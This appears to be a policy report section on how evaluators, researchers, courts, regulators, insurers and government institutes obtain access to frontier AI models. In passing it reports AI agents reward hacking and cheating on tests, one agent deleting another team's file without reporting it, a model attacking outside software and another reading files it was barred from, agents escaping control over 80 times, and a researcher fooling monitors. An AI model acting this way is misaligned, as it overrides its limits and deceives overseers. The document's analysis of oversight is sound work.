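The terms for the Hugging Face report were looser than those for an ordinary pre-release test. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Communications staff have no special knowledge of security, so their involvement suggests that the review covered more than secrets, though it doesn't show that anyone removed an unwelcome finding. The published post is quite critical, and warns that if future models appear better behaved, they may only have learned to evade detection.

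Anthropic lets some outside reviewers read the redacted passages in its risk reports and comment on the redactions, as METR has done. The statement at the top of the Hugging Face report serves the same purpose. This method requires a developer to give up almost no secrecy, so refusing it is harder to explain.

The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, is an attempt to set such terms in advance. It lists "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, covering independence, access and openness about the results. On access, Charnock and colleagues quote its requirement for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Tying access to the question is sensible, since evaluators don't need material unrelated to what they are testing. But it also lets a developer reduce the access it must provide by agreeing to a narrower question. The Hugging Face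 investigators could answer most of their seven questions with the material they got, but it would not have been enough to answer the questions left out.

### Researchers without a contract

Most people who study AI models have no separate agreement with the developer. They use the public product under its ordinary terms, which can forbid their research. Anthropic's usage policy has prohibited deliberately bypassing a model's restrictions to obtain harmful output without the company's prior authorisation. OpenAI's terms have prohibited bypassing its protective measures. These rules make sense against criminals, but they also restrict researchers, who have to try to bypass a safeguard in order to test it.

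A researcher who breaks the rules may lose their account, and with it the means to finish or repeat the study. Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was collecting evidence that its image generator would reproduce scenes from well-known films, and banned him again when he opened new accounts. Legal threats are rarer, but a graduate student can't easily judge how likely one is.

In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, and hundreds of researchers signed an accompanying open letter. They asked for two promises:

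- a legal safe harbour, in which the company agrees not to sue good-faith researchers who follow rules on disclosure and privacy;
- a technical safe harbour, in which it agrees not to suspend their accounts, or at least provides an independent appeal.

The second is harder for a company to grant, because a request for help with a nerve agent looks the same whether the purpose is research or murder, and waiting to find out risks other people's lives. The proposal would let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers beforehand, so that the company doesn't have to guess their purpose and can't choose only friendly researchers.

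OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its existing promise for security research to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research. Longpre and colleagues thought the limits of the new promise were still unclear. Some other companies kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith, so their promises give the least protection to the researchers who have annoyed them most. The EU code's safe harbour is firmer, but it protects only evaluators the developer has approved.

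In October 2024 the US government turned down a request to exempt AI safety research from copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the researchers' main obstacle was the companies' control over accounts, which the exemption wouldn't have changed.

OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give selected researchers free use of their models. OpenAI's has offered up to $1,000 in credits, enough for a modest experiment. The Hugging Face investigators used about 400 times that amount in six days. These programmes mostly subsidise the ordinary product, without giving access to the chain of thought or to a version with fewer safeguards.

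Researchers who use the ordinary product also can't see everything the model can do. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Claude Fable 5 passes a wide, sometimes absurdly wide, range of biology questions to the older Opus 4.8. This routing may be a good safeguard, but a biologist trying to measure what Fable knows could end up measuring Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic has also taken measures against using Fable for advanced machine-learning research that might help rivals.

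Researchers can also test models through schemes for reporting flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have each offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many dangerous questions. These bounties pay people to do what the terms of service otherwise forbid. But they cover only the flaws the company chooses, and OpenAI's biology bounties have required participants to sign nondisclosure agreements, which can stop them from telling anyone what they found.

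*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system closer to the one for reporting flaws in ordinary software. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form, and each developer would accept reports about any kind of harm. A central body would pass the reports on to the affected developers, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on another's. Today researchers have to contact each company separately, if it has an address for such reports.

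### Testing without an invitation

Gray Swan launched its tracker on December 1, 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each version repeated five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

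| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too wide to be chance. The order at the top is less certain, because a rate of 0.8% may amount to only a few runs. The table would still help a company choose an agent to work unsupervised on its files, and it covers models whose developers might never have agreed to an audit. Buyers can use the same method to compare safeguards. Gray Swan's attacks seeking help with chemical weapons had a single-attempt success rate of 1.4% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon.

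The two Google models differ more than Neon and any OpenAI model in the table, which is a reason not to read the table as a ranking of companies. The table can't show whether Google trained Neon differently, tested it more, or simply built a more capable model that had less need to cheat.

The first row also shows the tracker's biggest blind spot, which is that it covers only released models. OpenAI's public model cheated least, five months after OpenAI's agents had carried out the best-known act of reward hacking so far. Nearly all those agents ran on an internal model that customers couldn't use, so the tracker could not have included it, and outsiders could find out about it only by invitation.

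Gray Swan has also worked with OpenAI, one of the companies it ranks, on tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release. This is no evidence that the results favour OpenAI, and the large differences would be hard to produce by leniency alone. But outsiders can't rerun the benchmark to check, because its questions are private. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) notes that most public safety data still come from developers' own evaluations, and a tester with some commercial ties is a considerable improvement on that.

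### Does selective access distort the record?

A developer that controls access can influence the published record at several points. It chooses the evaluator, the version of the model, how long the evaluation lasts and often the questions. It may then approve the text, and the evaluator may hope to be invited back. These all push towards a more flattering record, so some bias is likely, though nobody has measured how much.

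Developers do publish some unfavorable findings. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra never attacked a planted decoy during difficult hacking tasks. In a different simulation run by UK AISI, it attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs where the instructions didn't mention internet access. An explicit ban cut this to 2 in 500. OpenAI published these results alongside its own. Anthropic reported that an outside partner had seen Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. In a separate exercise, METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers, playing an AI model, had disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort, although monitoring the researcher's notes would have exposed the plan almost at once.

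Published faults are therefore more trustworthy than published clean results, because every pressure in the arrangement works against publishing a fault. A clean result may mean that the model is safe, that testing lasted only three days, or that somebody removed a question from the list. Having no published results is even less reassuring, since a developer that gives evaluators no access has no bad findings to suppress.

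Developers point out that for most of this period no law required them to give outsiders access, and American law still largely doesn't. Charnock and colleagues agree that companies often undertake outside assessments that they could legally skip. OpenAI could have withheld the Hugging Face transcripts, but it shared more than it had first agreed to, which led to a long public account of its agents behaving badly. If the press and critics respond to each disclosure by attacking whatever was withheld, competitors will learn to disclose nothing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) adds that outside assessments are meant to complement internal ones, and they can be useful without covering everything.

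This is a good reason to give OpenAI more credit than a company that stays silent, but it doesn't make the record representative, because the developer chose what to offer and so what the record includes. The reply is also weaker in Europe, where companies that signed the code have promised outside evaluation and can no longer call all of it a favour. METR's worry about discouraging future invitations makes sense only while developers are free to withhold them.

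## Access for courts, regulators, buyers and insurers

People who sue a developer can get information from it without its consent. Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, inspect its data and question its staff under oath, in a process called discovery. A judge can order a reluctant party to cooperate and penalise it if it still refuses.

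A lawsuit usually concerns past events, so the parties need different evidence from a safety evaluator. The newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement want to know whether the company copied their articles to train its models, and how often ChatGPT has repeated those articles to users. They can look for the first answer in the training data and the second in records of past conversations. They don't need gradients or a model that will answer questions about viruses, as a safety evaluator might.

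### The training data

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 and two months later asked it for a list of every item in the training data, along with documents about the use of Times articles. OpenAI offered to let the plaintiffs inspect the data instead, and told the court in September 2024 that it had no tools to search the data efficiently. It proposed a "sandbox", a single room in San Francisco where the plaintiffs could search the data on OpenAI's laptops, and the court ordered one. Neither of the plaintiffs' main law firms had an office in the city, so the work required many trips across the country. The News Plaintiffs (2026), a group of publishers that includes the Times, describe these events in a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI.

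The plaintiffs also depended on OpenAI to maintain the two virtual machines it had provided for the searches. Late in 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased data from one of them. The plaintiffs had to redo weeks of work, according to *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024).

In a separate case in California, the authors Sarah Silverman, Ta-Nehisi Coates and Paul Tremblay agreed to similar terms. Their representatives could view the data only on an offline computer in a secure room at OpenAI's headquarters. Futurism describes this as the first time OpenAI had let an outside party see its training data, which would mean that copyright lawyers saw it before any safety evaluator did.

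The *Stipulated order regarding protective order in NYT and newspapers cases* (2025) also limits who can read what the lawyers find. OpenAI can mark material as source code or for "attorneys' eyes only". The plaintiffs' outside lawyers and designated in-house lawyers may then see it, but the newspapers' reporters may not.

The publishers now say much of this effort was unnecessary. In April 2026 they questioned OpenAI's representative under oath again, after the court found him poorly prepared for the first session. They say his testimony showed that OpenAI could search its training data and conversation logs, and had already searched for the publishers' content. The New York Times (2026), itself a plaintiff, reports that the public version of the testimony is largely redacted, so outsiders can't check this. If the publishers are right, outsiders spent more than a year searching from a locked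 room while the company had better tools. Apollo Research's equal-access proposal would address the same problem in safety testing.

Compelled access is also slow. By July 2026 the dispute had taken at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences. But a plaintiff has no reason to soften a finding in the hope of being given access again. Plaintiffs are tempted to exaggerate instead, which is why the other side gets to respond.

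### Twenty million conversations

OpenAI keeps tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations as a normal part of its business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who was handling the evidence, ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete (*In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, Wang, 2025). The two sides agreed to end that ongoing duty in October.

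The Times originally wanted 120 million conversations. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI offered 20 million and said it would need about 12 weeks to anonymise them. OpenAI then resisted handing over the whole sample and proposed instead to search it for conversations involving the plaintiffs. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

OpenAI (2025) objected that the users were not parties to the lawsuit. It also said the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% of the conversations were irrelevant to their claims about ChatGPT's outputs. In a letter quoted by Willison (2025), the company pointed out that courts don't let people who sue Google read the private emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. Even with names removed, someone who mentions a rare illness, an employer and a small town may still be recognisable.

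Wang answered that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, given the removal of identifying details and the limits on who could read the logs. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) reports that he found Wang had adequately weighed users' privacy against the relevance of the logs.

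Some critics reply that a company worried about privacy shouldn't have kept so many conversations. Ryan Kriger, a university lecturer, makes this point in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*. The criticism of OpenAI is fair, but the lawyers will still read its users' conversations.

The better argument for producing the whole sample is that the publishers can't work out how often ChatGPT repeats an article without also seeing the conversations in which it didn't. On OpenAI's figures, fewer than 2,000 of the 20 million conversations are relevant. At that rate, ten billion conversations could include up to a million relevant ones. A search run by OpenAI would also have let the defendant select the evidence.

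This calculation works only if the sample is representative, and the publishers now say it isn't. They accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, replacing millions of those they had requested, and redacting the rest so heavily that the sample became "unusable". They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to instruct the jury that the logs show, or would have shown, substantial copying. Whatever the court decides about OpenAI's conduct, redacting details that identify users may also remove evidence.

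In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. The publishers want the logs because they show what ChatGPT did without the filter, which is much the same reason that safety testers want a model with reduced safeguards.

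### Subpoenas and California's lawsuit

Regulators can demand evidence before suing. The European Commission can do so under the AI Act, and American state attorneys general can issue investigative subpoenas (legal demands for information) to enforce consumer protection law.

California served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The state wanted more details about the security and risks of OpenAI's models, Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI also told the state that it had lost control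 of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

OpenAI says that it has worked constructively with the state and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to volunteer little information, because whatever it hands over may become evidence against it.

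An earlier California investigation produced more cooperation. The state spent a year and a half examining OpenAI's restructuring plans and won promises about safety and the use of charitable assets, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). OpenAI presumably wanted to restructure without opposition, which gave it a reason to bargain that it lacked in 2026.

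Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. The case relies on general nuisance and unfair competition laws, which don't depend on SB 53's narrow definition of a safety incident.

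Discovery in this case could go well beyond what METR saw. To support its allegations, the state could seek:

- records of all the 80-odd incidents, including the transcripts and any alerts;
- the internal safety policies that OpenAI allegedly broke;
- messages about the decision to test models without their usual safeguards;
- sworn testimony from the managers and engineers involved;
- evidence on the subjects that METR's agreed scope excluded.

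The state could ask for all of this, but OpenAI can contest each request. A settlement could also end the case before much of the evidence becomes public.

Florida's Attorney General filed a consumer protection suit while claiming personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements, and made the other allegations "upon information and belief". Separately, state prosecutors opened a criminal investigation after reading the conversations between ChatGPT and the gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Such logs can show what the chatbot told one person. The state would need other conversations and the company's internal records to find out whether the chatbot gives many people similar answers and whether staff knew.

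A discrimination investigation would need different evidence. If a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, a regulator would want to compare how the model treated similar applicants from different groups. The bank would hold most of those records, and the developer might never have seen them, so a regulator could miss the discrimination even with full access to the developer.

### What buyers and insurers can ask for

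Buyers and insurers can't issue subpoenas, but they can refuse a deal. A hospital choosing a model wants to know how often it gets medical facts wrong, whether patient data could leak, and whether the developer might change it without warning. An insurer wants to know how likely a claim is and how much it would cost.

*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) describes how buyers, insurers and investors could create demand for audits. Large companies could insist on one before buying a model. Insurers could require one before covering AI developers or clients that rely on AI for important work. Investors could also ask for one, especially before a developer goes public.

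Kahn gives no example of a contract or policy that already requires a frontier audit. Brundage told Kahn that insurance was "moving quickly". He also said that the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that funds AVERI, sees audits as a way to check compliance with the standards the company is writing. AVERI and the insurer would both benefit from demand for audits, so their optimism is weak evidence that the demand exists.

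An insurer might prefer to share one audit across many clients. Suppose a policy would pay $10 million if a model failed badly, and the insurer doesn't know whether the yearly chance of that is 1% or 5%. The expected cost is either $100,000 or $500,000 a year. An audit of the developer at AAL-2 would cost at least $1 million, which is too much for one policy. Spread over 1,000 clients that use the same model, it would cost at least $1,000 each. But one fault could lead all 1,000 clients to claim at once, so an insurer might decide to exclude the risk.

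An insurer has an advantage over an auditor paid by the developer because it loses money if it believes a false report. But its loss is capped at the policy limit. If a disaster costs third parties $50 billion and the policy pays $100 million, the insurer has little financial reason to care about the rest.

Brundage and colleagues want national governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, so that everyone knows what is covered. They also want governments to make explicit cover for AI risks a condition of buying from a frontier developer, and to write audit requirements into public purchasing, with the strongest requirements in areas such as health and defence.

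The purchasing proposal is appealing because a government can set conditions on what it buys without regulating every private sale. If the audit covers the developer's whole organisation, other customers benefit too. But a developer that doesn't want government contracts could ignore the rule, and an agency that badly wants a particular model might waive it. Qualified auditors are also scarce, so a broad requirement could leave agencies choosing between poor audits and no model. Starting with hospitals and other high-stakes uses would make the shortage easier to manage.

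### Could one audit serve them all?

These groups differ in their power to obtain evidence and in what they may do with it.

| Who wants access | Can they compel it? | What they see | Does the public learn the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright plaintiffs | Yes, through a judge | Training data, past conversations, internal messages | Partly; court filings are often redacted |
| State attorney general | Yes, by subpoena and then through a lawsuit | In California so far, mostly public material and redacted messages, by the state's account | The allegations, though much of the evidence may stay confidential |
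| Business buyer | No, but it can refuse to buy | What the seller agrees to show | Only if the contract allows it |
| Government buyer | Only as a condition of the sale | Under the Brundage proposal, audit results | Depends on the purchasing terms |
| Insurer | No, but it can refuse cover | What the applicant agrees to show | Only if both sides agree |

Brundage and colleagues expect users, policymakers, investors and insurers to rely on frontier audits. Boards and sometimes regulators would get the full report, and everyone else would get a shorter one. These groups would need much of the same basic information. California and an insurer pricing OpenAI's risk would both want to know about the 80-odd losses of control, and a hospital might too. If one auditor assembled a list of the company's models, incidents and release decisions, the company would have to answer questions about them only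 once, and would find it harder to give each group a different account.

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. An auditor could examine all four thoroughly without searching the training data for a newspaper article, so the audit might not provide the evidence needed in the copyright cases.

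A buyer needs findings about the current model, and those go out of date when the model changes. But a court may need to know what an old version did before the developer fixed it, so auditors would have to keep their evidence long after their conclusions were out of date.

Sharing an audit report could make it less candid. An engineer may speak frankly to an auditor who reports to the board, but less frankly if a plaintiff could obtain the notes. Developers can't assume that courts will protect such material. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reports that Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected OpenAI's confidentiality claims for most of a set of internal messages about training and deleted book data, because they didn't qualify as legal advice. A developer might respond by commissioning narrower audits or having its lawyers run them. But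 managers who know that a report may surface in court also have a strong reason to fix the problems it describes.

Sharing one set of basic facts, with separate tests and reuse rules for each purpose, is more realistic than using a single audit for every purpose. An insurer could receive the number and severity of incidents without reading anyone's conversations, while the state's lawyers might need the full transcripts.

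## What government testing institutes receive

Most government testing institutes have to ask developers for access, whereas a court can order a developer to hand over evidence. The two most active institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested dozens of frontier models, many of them before release. They needed the developer's agreement unless it had published the model's weights.

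### Two institutes that cannot insist

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement and technical standards. Neither institute is a regulator, so neither can require developers to provide a model or stop its release.

The British institute is much larger, although most leading developers are American. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

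Developers have their own reasons to cooperate. Some tests require knowledge that a company can't legally hold. For example, only someone who knows the secrets of nuclear weapon design can check whether a model's answers reveal them. Voluntary tests also give companies an argument against compulsory ones. When CAISI announced new agreements in May 2026, the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, praised it as the right place for voluntary work with AI companies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*.

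### Early promises and the first joint tests

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government early or priority access to their models. Ten months later, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the UK's AI Safety Institute anything close to access before release. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. The Financial Times had earlier reported that the companies, having already promised access, wanted to know how long the tests would take and how the institute would give them feedback. These were reasonable questions to ask a body only a few months old.

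In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by OpenAI's o1, and published a report on each before the end of the year. In one part of the o1 test, the American team gave the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges. It solved 45%, while the best older model in the comparison solved 35%.

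UK AISI had tested more than 30 models in about two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Testing several models in turn allowed it to compare their safeguards against biological misuse. Its testers took 10 minutes to find a general way past one model's safeguards, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. They eventually found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The report mostly doesn't name the models, which probably makes developers more willing to take part but leaves customers unable to tell which product's safeguards took longest to bypass.

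The count of 30 also doesn't measure how much access the institute had each time. The institute has read chains of thought and tested models with some safety filters off, but it faces the same deadlines as private evaluators, for example with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### What CAISI obtained in May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Those partnerships were with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson described them as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

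The agreement with xAI stands out because the company has announced very little other outside testing. But a signed agreement doesn't prove that a test took place, and NIST doesn't list which companies' models CAISI has tested.

The agreements cover evaluations before release, assessments after it, and joint research. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. The public has seen reports on only a handful of these evaluations. One model can go through several evaluations, so the total doesn't show that CAISI had tested more models than UK AISI.

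NIST says developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. But it doesn't say whether evaluators can see the chain of thought or access model internals, or how long they have. Without those details, outsiders can't tell where the arrangement falls on the scale of access levels that Charnock and colleagues propose.

The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which are computer systems and rooms approved for handling government secrets. NIST says the agreements "support" such testing, while Nextgov/FCW goes further and reports that the models "will be tested" there. In a classified environment, evaluators can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons, or test it on software flaws that only the government knows about, neither of which can be done safely in an unclassified test. But the results may be secret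 too. A developer might learn that its model had failed without its engineers being allowed to see the question, which would make the problem harder to fix.

NIST says the agreements are meant to help developers improve their products voluntarily and to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and "the state of international AI competition". The same test could serve both purposes, and the announcement mentions no limit on what else the government may use the results for.

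### The agencies behind the tests

CAISI can bring in other parts of the government through a group called the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The Biden administration created the group in November 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the Department of Defense, including its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the National Security Agency (NSA);
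- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories;
- Homeland Security, along with its cybersecurity agency, CISA;
- the National Institutes of Health.

More than 10 agencies were taking part by May 2026. They contribute expertise and equipment, and they jointly develop tests, assess risks, and run red-teaming exercises. Under the 2026 agreements, their staff may help evaluate the developers' models. A company that works with CAISI may therefore also be giving evaluators from the Pentagon or the NSA access to its model.

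The taskforce covers nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, and "conventional military capabilities". Most of these fit the usual kind of safety test, in which an evaluator checks whether a model would help someone cause a disaster. Conventional military capabilities are different because the United States has a large conventional military and wants it to be effective.

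NIST doesn't explain what the tests in this area involve. They might measure whether a model would help a hostile state improve its missiles or plan an attack, which a national security taskforce would be expected to assess. But a model's score on attack planning is the same whoever uses the model, so the results could also show how useful it would be to the Pentagon, which sits on the taskforce. Membership of the taskforce doesn't establish whether the NSA or the armed forces go on to use what they learn in operations.

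### From safety to competition

The American institute has had three names in three years. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced the AI Safety Institute with CAISI in June 2025, and by October 2026 the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The institute's assignments have also changed.

In 2024 NIST said the US AI Safety Institute's taskforce would manage the "national security and public safety implications" of AI. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign AI systems and international competition. It was also to oppose foreign regulation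 of American technology that the Commerce Department saw as burdensome. Lutnick's plan was for CAISI to lead unclassified evaluations, but less than a year later its agreements with developers provided for classified testing.

The change was less abrupt than the names suggest. The Biden administration had already put the Pentagon and the NSA on the taskforce, and had mentioned maintaining American leadership in AI when it announced the taskforce. Britain also changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025, when it dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's priorities. The new element for CAISI was the instruction to compare American models with foreign ones.

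CAISI didn't need permission to test models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because DeepSeek publishes its weights. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI selected. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their material. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on May 1, 2026.

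These reports are useful to a company considering a DeepSeek model, whatever CAISI's motive for writing them. Other researchers can also download the weights and repeat the tests, which they can't do with an unreleased American model. But the comparison may favor closed models. Someone who runs downloaded weights gets none of the filters that DeepSeek might add to its own service, while a closed model's interface may have filters built in. CAISI also has a duty to promote American AI, and it chooses which American models to use for comparison. That choice can't easily explain a gap as wide as the one between 94% and 8%, but a closer result would deserve more suspicion.

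### The halt to publication

In June 2026, Trump administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its reviews of AI models, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The halt was to last while the administration put Executive Order 14409, its new early-access scheme, into effect. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and sharing its findings inside the government.

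The Journal reported that the officials acted amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Anthropic's Mythos to carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. If a public report says a model is exceptionally good at finding software flaws, foreign spies learn which weights are worth stealing. A detailed description of the test could also help a developer train a model to pass it. But CAISI could still publish its general conclusions without the dangerous details, as the British institute does. Without CAISI's reports, the main public account of its tests is whatever the developer chooses to include in its system card. A company can write that the government tested its model, and readers have no way to learn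 what the government concluded.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt on June 26 in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and strengthen the American AI industry. He also praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones and for exposing security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. Budd supported the NSA's role, but he wanted the two agencies to work together and CAISI to publish its research "to the extent possible". His objection shows that the halt also had drawbacks for people who see CAISI mainly as a way to compete with China.

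By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. On November 8, ABC News was still reporting that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House had also declined to hand over key documents about its wider testing framework, despite an agreement it made after a freedom of information lawsuit.

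On October 28, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or bad purposes. It was the first benchmark from a partnership that Scale and the institute had announced in February 2025. The government chose chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, which Scale's researchers had expected them to do.

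This is useful research, but CAISI has not resumed publishing its own assessments. Scale published the benchmark and tested the models, and FedScoop gives no indication that Scale released any of CAISI's findings about unreleased models. Scale also has ties that a government institute was supposed to avoid. It sells testing services to governments and companies, and Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025.

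The institute's independence has since weakened. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information. About six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the institute. If so, Cairncross had already been invited when he helped to stop the institute's reports.

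A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions about AI are made. Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the institute more attention and perhaps more money, which is plausible given how small its budget is. Critics worry that officials will soften or suppress findings that displease the AI industry. Outsiders can't check whether this is happening while the reports stay secret.

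### Who sees a model first

On September 24, 2026, Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported in Politico that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from Cairncross's office. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

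The administration said it wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, a reason also given in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official also told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The first reason is stronger. If a new model can find flaws in the software that runs American hospitals, the US government has an interest in fixing them before anyone else, even an ally, gets the model. Every additional organisation that holds an unreleased model also adds some risk of a leak or an accident. UK AISI had an accident two months earlier, though the administration isn't reported to have mentioned it.

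Executive Order 14409 provides for government access up to 30 days before a model's wider release. If American agencies used all 30 days and the British institute had to wait for them to finish, it couldn't start testing before release unless the developer postponed the launch. The American and British institutes avoided this problem in 2024 by testing the same models together. Joint tests also let each team catch the other's mistakes.

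Anthropic appeared to comply, releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 only to "a set of U.S. organizations". It said it was working with the US government to extend access to other partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to UK AISI. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had no access to the model. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

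It is less clear what OpenAI did. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, released the same month, includes tests that UK AISI carried out before release. This is compatible with the request if American agencies had already finished their own, or if the request came later.

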